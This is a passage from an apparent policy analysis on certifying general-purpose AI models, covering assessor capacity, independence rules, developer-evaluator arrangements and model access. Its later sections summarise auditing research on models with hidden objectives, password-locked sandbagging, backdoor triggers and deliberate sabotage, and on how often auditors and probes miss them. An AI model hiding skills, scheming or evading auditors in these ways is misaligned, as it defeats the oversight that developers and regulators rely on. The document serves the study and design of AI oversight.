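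Even shorter assessments would take up much of the specialists' time. If every new model had to go through the 300-hour hospital test, five specialists who each managed 30 hours of testing a week would need two weeks for one model and eight weeks for four. With four releases every seven weeks, they would fall further and further behind, even without testing anything in biology or looking at another company's models. The load would be manageable if the certifier tested routine versions automatically and reserved its specialists for new generations and major changes. It would then need someone competent to decide which releases count as routine.

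To hire more assessors, notified bodies would have to compete with AI companies, which want the same people and can pay them more. If certification became compulsory before there were enough assessors, the authorities would have to either hold up releases or lower the standard for assessors. Phasing in the requirement would avoid this, for instance by starting with only the most capable new models.

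### Testing the assessors

Qualifications and procedures are indirect evidence that assessors can spot faults. Testing assessors on known faults is more direct.

With Tarn's cooperation, an organiser could test assessors by planting faults, such as removing a week of test logs from a copy of the technical file, changing a date so that a release appeared to come before its safety test, and switching off the monitoring of linked accounts in a test version of the agent. The assessors would know that such trials happen, but not when. If they found 14 of 20 planted faults, the notifying authority would have evidence of their competence that it couldn't get from their CVs. The trials could only include kinds of fault that the organiser had thought of.

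Having a second body repeat the assessment avoids this limit, because the faults are real. It also allows an estimate of how many faults both bodies missed. Suppose the first body finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second body found half of the first body's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults. The total would then be about 20. Together the bodies found 16 different faults, so about four would remain.

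The calculation assumes that the two bodies search independently. If both used the same public tools, they would tend to find the same problems. With 9 problems in common, the estimate would fall to about 13, the number the two had found between them, so it would look as if none were left to find. The second body should therefore use different methods, and ideally shouldn't see the first one's report until it has finished.

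Laboratories in other fields take part in proficiency trials, in which an organiser sends everyone the same sample and compares the results. CEN/CLC/TR 17894 lists the providers of such trials among the organisations in the accreditation system. For AI, the sample would be a fixed copy of a model that every notified body tests in the same month. The organiser would need to know the model's ability beforehand, because with only three or four bodies, all the results could be too low and their average wouldn't be a reliable standard.

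The organiser of a test for assessors could make a model with a hidden skill to see whether they can find it. It would take a model that writes good programs in an obscure computer language and train it to write bad ones unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. With the phrase, the model solves 80% of the tasks. The assessors get a copy of the model without the phrase and report the highest score they think it can reach. A body that reports 30% has taken the model's poor performance at face value. One that retrains its copy on a few dozen good programs and reports 75% has shown skill in elicitation. The hidden skill should be harmless, so that a leaked copy does no damage. A skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that was never brought out, so a good result would be encouraging but not conclusive.

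Poor results should have consequences, and Article 37 of the law on high-risk systems already provides a suitable mechanism. The article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, requires the Commission to investigate, where necessary, when there are reasons to doubt a notified body's competence. The notifying authority must give the Commission the relevant information on request. Reasons for doubt are now most likely to emerge after something has gone wrong, and regular trials would reveal them earlier.

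### When assessors use AI themselves

An assessor with 10,000 transcripts of attempted attacks won't read them all. AI models could sort the transcripts, search training data, draft new attacks and compare a technical file with the legal requirements. Without such help, a notified body would struggle to keep up with a company that releases a model every few weeks.

Article 31 contains little about notified bodies' use of AI tools. It allows a body to use high-risk AI systems that have passed an assessment if its operations need them, but most of the relevant tools wouldn't be high-risk. Its confidentiality rules are more of an obstacle. If the body pasted Tarn's filter settings into a competitor's chatbot, it would be sending them to a company that could profit from them. The body could avoid this by running a model with published weights on its own computers, though that model might be weaker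 than the one under assessment.

The assessor also has to know how often the tool is wrong, which can be hard to measure when the important cases are rare. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 transcripts show a successful attack, and the AI tool flags 35 of them and nothing else. A careful assessor then reads 400 of the remaining transcripts, chosen at random, to check for missed attacks. The chance of finding any of the five is less than one in five, so the assessor will probably see no sign that the tool missed anything.

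It would be better to mix in 100 transcripts of attacks known to have succeeded and count how many the tool flags. The transcripts should include unusual methods, and some should come from models made by the same company as the tool, in case it flags those less often. The body would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updated the tool, which could be as often as Tarn updates its agent.

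## Independence: who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An assessor may leave a fault out of its report because the company under assessment pays its fees, controls its access or is about to hire the assessor's best people. The AI Act has rules to protect the notified bodies that assess high-risk systems from such pressures. The private evaluators who now test general-purpose models work mostly on terms agreed with the developers, and those terms changed considerably in the autumn of 2026.

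### Independence, impartiality and integrity

Independence concerns an assessor's position, impartiality its judgement, and integrity its conduct. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor with integrity reports what it found even when doing so harms its own interests.

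An assessor can be independent, impartial or honest without being all three. An inspector whose brother manages a cooker factory isn't independent of it, but she may judge its cookers fairly. A colleague with no ties to the factory may be so sure its cookers are bad that he barely looks at the test results. The law relies heavily on independence because an authority can check it from contracts and share registers before an assessor starts work, while bias and dishonesty usually come to light much later, if at all.

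### The rules in Article 31

Article 31(4), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose high-risk system it assesses, the provider's competitors, and any other operator with an economic interest in the system, such as an importer. It still allows assessed systems to be used for personal purposes or when the body needs them for its own work.

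Paragraph 5 bars the body, its top management and its assessment staff from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and from representing anyone who does these things. They must also avoid any activity, particularly consultancy, that "might conflict with their independence of judgement or integrity".

Under paragraph 6, the body must have documented procedures that safeguard impartiality throughout the organisation. Paragraph 7 requires confidentiality from its staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors, unless the law requires disclosure. Staff must observe professional secrecy about everything they learn in their work, except towards the notifying authorities of the country where they do that work.

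The rule on competitors must concern ties other than ordinary certification contracts, such as shared ownership. If such a contract made a body dependent on its client, no body could certify two rival manufacturers, and most of them do. Article 31 has no rule on fees. It also omits a rule in the 2008 Decision's model clauses that forbids a notified body to tie the pay of its managers and assessors to the number or results of assessments. An authority could still use paragraph 6 to object to a bonus for each certificate, but it would have to argue that the paragraph covers such bonuses.

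### Four hard cases

If a future law copied Article 31 for assessors of general-purpose models, several common arrangements would be in doubt.

**Joint research.** Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training gives models an incentive to subvert the company's controls, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An evaluator that helped to improve a training method has some reason to find that it works. In Apollo's favour, the joint work has produced unwelcome results, including evidence that models increasingly put their grader's preferences above users' instructions as training progresses. If paragraph 5 were copied, testing a finished method might be acceptable, but advising on how to fix it would look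 like consultancy. Moving the researchers to another team wouldn't help, because the paragraph binds the whole organisation.

**Using the assessed model.** Suppose an evaluator uses Tarn's coding agent to sort its transcripts. This poses little risk to its independence if it pays the list price and could quickly switch to another supplier. The risk is greater if Tarn supplies the service as a favour, because Tarn could withdraw it and stall any of the evaluator's other projects that depend on it. METR states that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model, and that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

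Article 31 has no rule on assessors who later work for the developer. The general clause in paragraph 5 could cover an assessor who negotiates a job with the developer while testing its model, but not one who finishes the assessment on Friday and starts the new job on Monday. A law for models should require assessors to report job talks immediately and withdraw from the assessment, and should impose a waiting period of perhaps a year before they can join the developer. Somebody would have to pay them during that period, or the rule would mainly discourage people from becoming assessors.

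**Donors with strong views.** METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Many people give to such organisations because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Paragraph 4 doesn't cover donors' opinions. A donor's fear of AI would push an evaluator to be stricter, whereas a client's fee would push it to be more lenient. Strictness can also be a fault if it keeps a safe model off the market for months. Fixing the pass mark before the test, publishing the list of donors and letting the developer appeal would remove most of this risk. A donor whose fortune is in one developer's shares creates a more ordinary conflict of interest, and the evaluator should turn down the money or the assignment.

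### The evidence on auditors paid by their clients

The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. The state already required many plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

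The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In the control group nothing changed. In the treatment group, of 233 plants, they changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed rate meant to cover proper measurement and leave a modest profit.
- They sent independent technical teams to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These visits are known as back-checks.
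- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors greatly underreported pollution. Those in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, whereas honest readings would have been spread out on both sides of it.

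Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time were more truthful at the treatment plants, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. Pollution in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

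Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment or back-checks. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that punished extreme violations. Still, randomised tests of audit systems are rare, and this one found a large effect on both the audit reports and pollution itself.

Assessors can also become lenient to keep customers who could go elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Because the state restricted the price of a test, leniency was one of the few ways garages could compete, and new garages seem to have used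 it to win their first customers. The study was observational, and places with many garages may differ in other ways, but the loss of customers whose cars failed fits well with the explanation that competition encouraged leniency.

### How far this applies to a few AI developers

The pressure to please clients may be even stronger for evaluators of the most capable models than it was for auditors in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who offended one could find work at another. An evaluator of these models might have only four possible clients. If each provides a quarter of its income, one honest report could force it to lay off a quarter of its staff.

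Central payment would transfer easily to AI, since it is simpler to collect money from five rich companies than from hundreds of textile plants. Random assignment would transfer less well. With four qualified assessors and two major models a year from each developer, an assessor would meet the same developer about once every two years. It would no longer fear losing the developer's business, because the developer wouldn't choose its assessor, but it could still hope for favours or jobs. Random assignment might also match a model with assessors who lack the relevant expertise, such as virologists assigned to test a coding agent.

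Back-checks work better for models in one respect, because a second team can test an identical copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week. But a disagreement between teams is much harder to interpret. The Gujarat auditors mostly knew the true reading or could easily have measured it. If one team reports that a model can't attack a hospital and another gets it to do so, the first team may have been dishonest or merely less skilled. Paying for accuracy would penalise lack of skill as well as dishonesty, and evaluators might respond by declining the hardest tests.

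The emissions study is a reason not to fix the shortage of assessors by licensing a dozen private firms and letting developers choose among them. The AI Act requires notified bodies to tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to shop around after failing but doesn't stop it from choosing the most lenient body at the start. But New York drivers cared only about the sticker, while AI developers may also want an assessment that governments and large customers believe. That would give them a reason to choose a strict assessor, at least when they expect to pass.

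### METR at Anthropic

Developers currently decide whether outside assessment happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, describes third-party assessments as something developers may arrange at the times and depths that seem most useful. METR once disclaimed a larger role, saying in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

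On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like" access. It had also set criteria for independence, under which evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

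Three weeks later METR published two assessments that show how useful these rights are. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published that view. Disagreeing was fairly comfortable, however, because METR accepted the main conclusion.

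The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and describe which important evidence was missing, but readers can't check its reasoning. By contrast, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

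Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. This is a good reason to be unhappy with the redactions. Readers can make do with the result when a laboratory uses an accepted method, but other researchers need the evidence to find mistakes when the method is in dispute. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also hard to dismiss, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could help others do it.

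*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By the standards of financial auditing, Gyges argues, METR might have to withdraw. METR could deal with many of these ties by keeping certain staff off certain assessments. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement at any time is a harder problem. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

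Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture itself and said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture still has an interest in keeping the contract.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A year earlier, OpenAI's terms were much tighter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required evaluators to submit their work for written approval before publishing. The outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

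OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026. The organisations publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The protocols also provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of each assessment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

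| Assessor | What it examines, and who decides | Limits on publication | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments, within the access Anthropic grants | Anthropic may redact non-public information | Donors fund METR; AI companies supply access and tokens |
| METR, at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI may redact and ask for delays | As above |
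| Apollo Research | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert controls and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment |
| Transluce | Selected tests of model behaviour; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
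| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment |

Goodfire's role is the furthest from a notified body's. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and under Article 31 that would be consultancy. Mowshowitz also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might sell itself to its client shouldn't certify that client's products, however good its work is.

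The rule on staff interviews affects Apollo most. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that most often exposes a gap between policy and practice.

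Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in more detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the wider organisation, so a serious fault in an internal model could go undisclosed outside it.

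Transluce will document these conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. AEF-1 covers the minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, including independence, access and transparency. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare developers, and a company that refused access its rivals allowed would be under pressure to explain why. But a voluntary standard can't oblige a developer to offer acceptable conditions, and an evaluator that refuses poor conditions may lose the work to a less demanding evaluator.

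NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he spoke of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The new terms are still clearly better than those of 2025, because an assessor can now tell the public when OpenAI has obstructed the assessment.

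### Assignment and payment

When the Commission chooses the notified body for a high-risk system, the provider still pays that body, so the AI Act matches only part of the Gujarat reform.

Under a scheme for general-purpose models, the AI Office could keep a list of qualified assessors. For each assessment, it would exclude those with a conflict of interest and choose at random from the rest who had the necessary skills. The provider could object on stated grounds but couldn't pick a replacement. The Office would also pay a second team to repeat perhaps one assessment in five, without telling the first team which ones.

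A levy on developers would fund the assessments. If assessments cost €20 million a year and the developers had a combined turnover of €100 billion, a levy of 0.02% would cover them. The levy should depend on a company's size, not on the number of assessments, so that no developer saves money by calling a new model a minor update. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows the Commission to charge the largest online platforms a similar fee for supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. To avoid the same problem, the formula for an AI levy should be in the law from the start.

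An authority that assigns assessors may favour some providers. If the Commission wanted a company to become a European AI champion, for example, it might assign that company a lenient assessor. Random selection also reduces this risk, provided that someone outside the AI Office can inspect how the Office compiled the list of assessors.

Rotation is a weaker remedy. Most violations in Gujarat went unreported even when auditors were barred from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. The plant still chose and paid each new auditor, who had the same reasons to please it as the old one. Rotation would also be expensive for AI models, because a new assessor may need months to learn a developer's systems. A market with four assessors would also soon run out of new ones. Rotating the lead assessor every few years while keeping the same organisation would be better.

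### Who may publish

Article 31(7) would prevent a notified body from publishing anything like METR's assessments without the provider's consent. In ordinary product safety this is tolerable, because a notified body that finds a dangerous fault can refuse the certificate. METR and Transluce can't stop a release, so most of their influence comes from publishing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little effect on developers' decisions.

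A certifier of models should have both powers, since the science is too unsettled for the public to accept a certificate alone. The full report should go to the AI Office on the day the assessor finishes it. The developer could then propose redactions for the public version, with a reason for each, and the Office would decide on any that the assessor disputed. There is precedent for giving confidential findings to a public authority, since notified bodies already have to open their files to their notifying authority.

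How long a developer could delay publication would matter as much as the assessor's right to publish. If Tarn could hold back a report for 60 days while releasing a new version every three weeks, it would be almost three versions ahead by the time customers read about the fault. With a two-week limit, after which the assessor could publish everything except instructions for causing harm, the developer would be the one who had to hurry.

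Staff may talk less freely to an assessor with strong publication rights, because they could be quoted, and developers may share only what they must. This is a serious objection to such rights in the voluntary arrangements of 2026, because a company that regrets its openness can withdraw. Under a compulsory scheme the assessor would have a legal right to the information, so the developer's goodwill would matter less.

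### Would strict separation exclude the best evaluators?

Read literally, a version of Article 31 for models would probably exclude some existing evaluators. It could bar Apollo from assessing OpenAI and rule out Goodfire, and METR would have to explain its tokens and shared offices. A body with no such ties might be independent largely because it had never tested a leading model. This may be why the Commission weighs its own experts' past contracts instead of excluding anyone who has had one.

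The law could treat an assessor's ties to the developer according to how much they could bias the verdict. Equity, pay that depends on the result and work on the safeguard under assessment should disqualify an assessor outright. Earlier joint research on something else could require disclosure and a waiting period. An evaluator barred by these rules could still write test questions, train assessors and submit evidence, but could not decide whether the model passes.

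The supply of able people also depends on money. METR's $71 million would pay 70 specialists half a million dollars each for two years, and most people who now take jobs at AI companies have never had a comparable offer from an independent assessor. Better methods would help too. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access. Once an insider has written down a good test, an outsider can run it without personal ties to the people who trained the model.

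A new scheme might have to accept some assessors with conflicts of interest for its first two or three years. The law should state when that exception ends, because the assessors who benefit from it will have good reason to want it extended.

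## Access to a model's internals

An assessor's conclusions about a general-purpose model depend on its level of access, which can range from an ordinary customer account to the model's weights. Under current law, the Commission can demand the weights, while a notified body assessing a high-risk system can ask for the trained model only as a last resort. Private evaluators get whatever access the developer agrees to. Deeper access helps, but in blind experiments so far, auditors have gained more from training data, and from permission to retrain a model, than from most tools for reading its internal activity.

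### What there is to inspect

Reading a model's weights explains very little about how it works, because no engineer gave any of them a meaning. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model that researchers often use in auditing experiments, has about 70 billion weights.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model splits the text into fragments called tokens and passes them through a series of layers, each of which represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations depend on the text, so an assessor studying why a model refused a particular request has to record the activations during that request.

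Much of the useful evidence is outside the model. It includes the training data, the source code, the results of the company's own tests, and records of how engineers trained the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls access to this evidence "outside-the-box" access. The assessor also needs to inspect the safeguards, which are often separate programs, such as a filter that checks users' requests before they reach the model and another that checks its answers. If Tarn had switched off a filter for one large customer, the assessor would find this in the configuration files, not in the weights.

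### From a customer account to the company's premises

Casper and colleagues argued that outside auditors of leading models had too little access for a rigorous audit. At the time, auditors generally had black-box access and perhaps a short description of the model. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so passing black-box tests doesn't prove that a model has no faults. These tests are particularly unreliable for finding backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached them.

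White-box access also allows stronger attacks. A tester with black-box access tries to break a safeguard by changing the prompt, looking at the answer and trying again. With white-box access, the tester can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to choose changes that bring the model closer to failing. This is harder with text than with images because words can't change by tiny amounts, but several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 started as gradient-based attacks on openly available models.

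*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the system behaves and don't depend on any theory of its inner workings. This is compatible with the case for deeper access, which matters most when black-box tests find nothing. If a tester gets Tarn's agent to attack the simulated hospital, the test has shown that it can, and nobody needs to see the activations to confirm it.

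The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, level 2 adds limited access to internals, and level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues interpret level 1 as the minimum under the Code. The table divides the same range into smaller steps and adds work on the company's premises.

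| Access | What the assessor can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | Send prompts and read the answers | Does the product help with this attack? |
| Black-box access to special versions | Switch off filters, use a copy trained without refusals, read the model's written reasoning | Does the model lack the skill, or do the safeguards hide it? |
| Limited internal access (grey-box) | See the probabilities of possible next tokens, train a copy on chosen examples | Does a little training reveal skills that the tests missed? |
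| White-box access | Record and change activations, compute gradients, test the filters separately | What information was the model using when it gave this answer? |
| On the premises, with records and staff | Compare the model with its training data, code and logs | Where did this behaviour come from, and did the company know about it? |

Researchers disagree on how to classify fine-tuning access. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access because it changes the weights. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on the assessor's own examples at level 2 because a company can offer it as a service without handing over the weights.

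Time limits what an assessor can do with access to a model's internals. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. More access usually takes more time to use, so four days of white-box access would have little practical value.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged level 2 "clearly within reach" of the leading companies. They also wrote that, as far as public information showed, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which covers model internals, has begun to change this.

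### How the main methods work

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers from a model and record the activations at one layer for each. They then find the weightings that best separate the two groups. For the common linear probe, the score of a new answer is:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

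Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The probe flags any answer that scores above a chosen threshold. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be deception. If the deceptive answers were also longer, for instance, it might mainly detect length.

With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can examine a model without choosing in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of the model's activations as a sum of "features", patterns that recur across many texts. Researchers train it to reproduce the original activations accurately while using only a few features at a time from a large stock. They then read the passages in which a feature is most active and give the feature a label, such as "criticism of government". An auditor can ask a suspect model ordinary questions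 and look for active features that seem out of place. The labels are interpretations by people or other models, so they can be wrong or too narrow.

A newer approach translates activations directly into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of a model:

- The target is the model under study, which stays unchanged.
- The verbaliser receives an activation from the target and writes a description of it.
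- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation.

Anthropic trains the verbaliser and reconstructor together and rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the descriptions showed that it had chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before reaching the end of the line.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In one case, a description mentioned words about a white jacket that were not in the text. An auditor can catch such an error by checking the text, but cannot check a description of the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Running the verbaliser also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per description, describing a 1,000-token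 answer at a single layer would take 300,000 tokens.

Fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few correct solutions can reveal hidden skills without explaining the model's internals. A large jump in the test score suggests that the model already had the skill, since it can't learn much from a handful of examples. Unlike the other methods, this one produces an ordinary test score, which an assessor can compare with a legal limit.

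### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure how well these methods work by hiding a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

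In an experiment where four teams audited a model for a hidden objective, three teams found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This is good evidence that an assessor should ask for training data. The result can't be treated as a detection rate, because there were only four teams and one model, and differences in skill may explain part of it. The researchers also couldn't repeat the experiment with the same teams, because they now knew the answer.

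Training data is less useful if the fault doesn't come from any particular documents. Anthropic therefore tested whether auditors could find a fault without it. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which one hidden motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors who could read the model's activations as text identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other interpretability tools. That is a large improvement, but a method that misses the fault at least 85% of the time would be of little use to a certifier.

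A model's hidden skills may matter even more to a certifier than its hidden motives. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. METR warned that its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the models with transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified only one correctly, missing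 one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones. The probes worked on one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also set off false alarms. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

The training worked much better than that score suggests. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors couldn't treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging. A certifier might not need that proof. If the law limited what a model could do, the certifier could train a copy and use the higher score, whatever caused the improvement.

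The demonstration had to come from the same kind of task as the test, so the certifier would first need a correct solution to the dangerous task. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked skills may be easier to recover than skills a model conceals because of goals it acquired in training.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) made experiments of this kind repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of cheating on impossible programming problems. Most of the models rarely confessed when questioned. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if at least one was correct.

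The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It counts as black-box, but the assessor would need the provider to allow this kind of prompting.

Tools that read or changed activations did worse than the best black-box tools. The activation tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads.

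Two cases illustrate why the average was so low. In a group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards regulation and criticism of government. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder also found a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have connected the feature to the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve.

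Other results are more encouraging. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that one AI agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, though the three models had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

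Auditors are good at finding faults that nobody has tried to hide, but much worse once someone has. A notified body therefore couldn't promise to catch a provider that had trained its model to fool auditors. These faults were also all planted in one round of narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually over months.

### Why a model is different from a weld

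An inspector who X-rays a weld on a pressure cooker has a drawing that shows where the weld should be and a standard, based on years of experience with failed welds, that limits how large a flaw may be. An electrical inspector can likewise compare a circuit with its diagram, in which every component has a known function.

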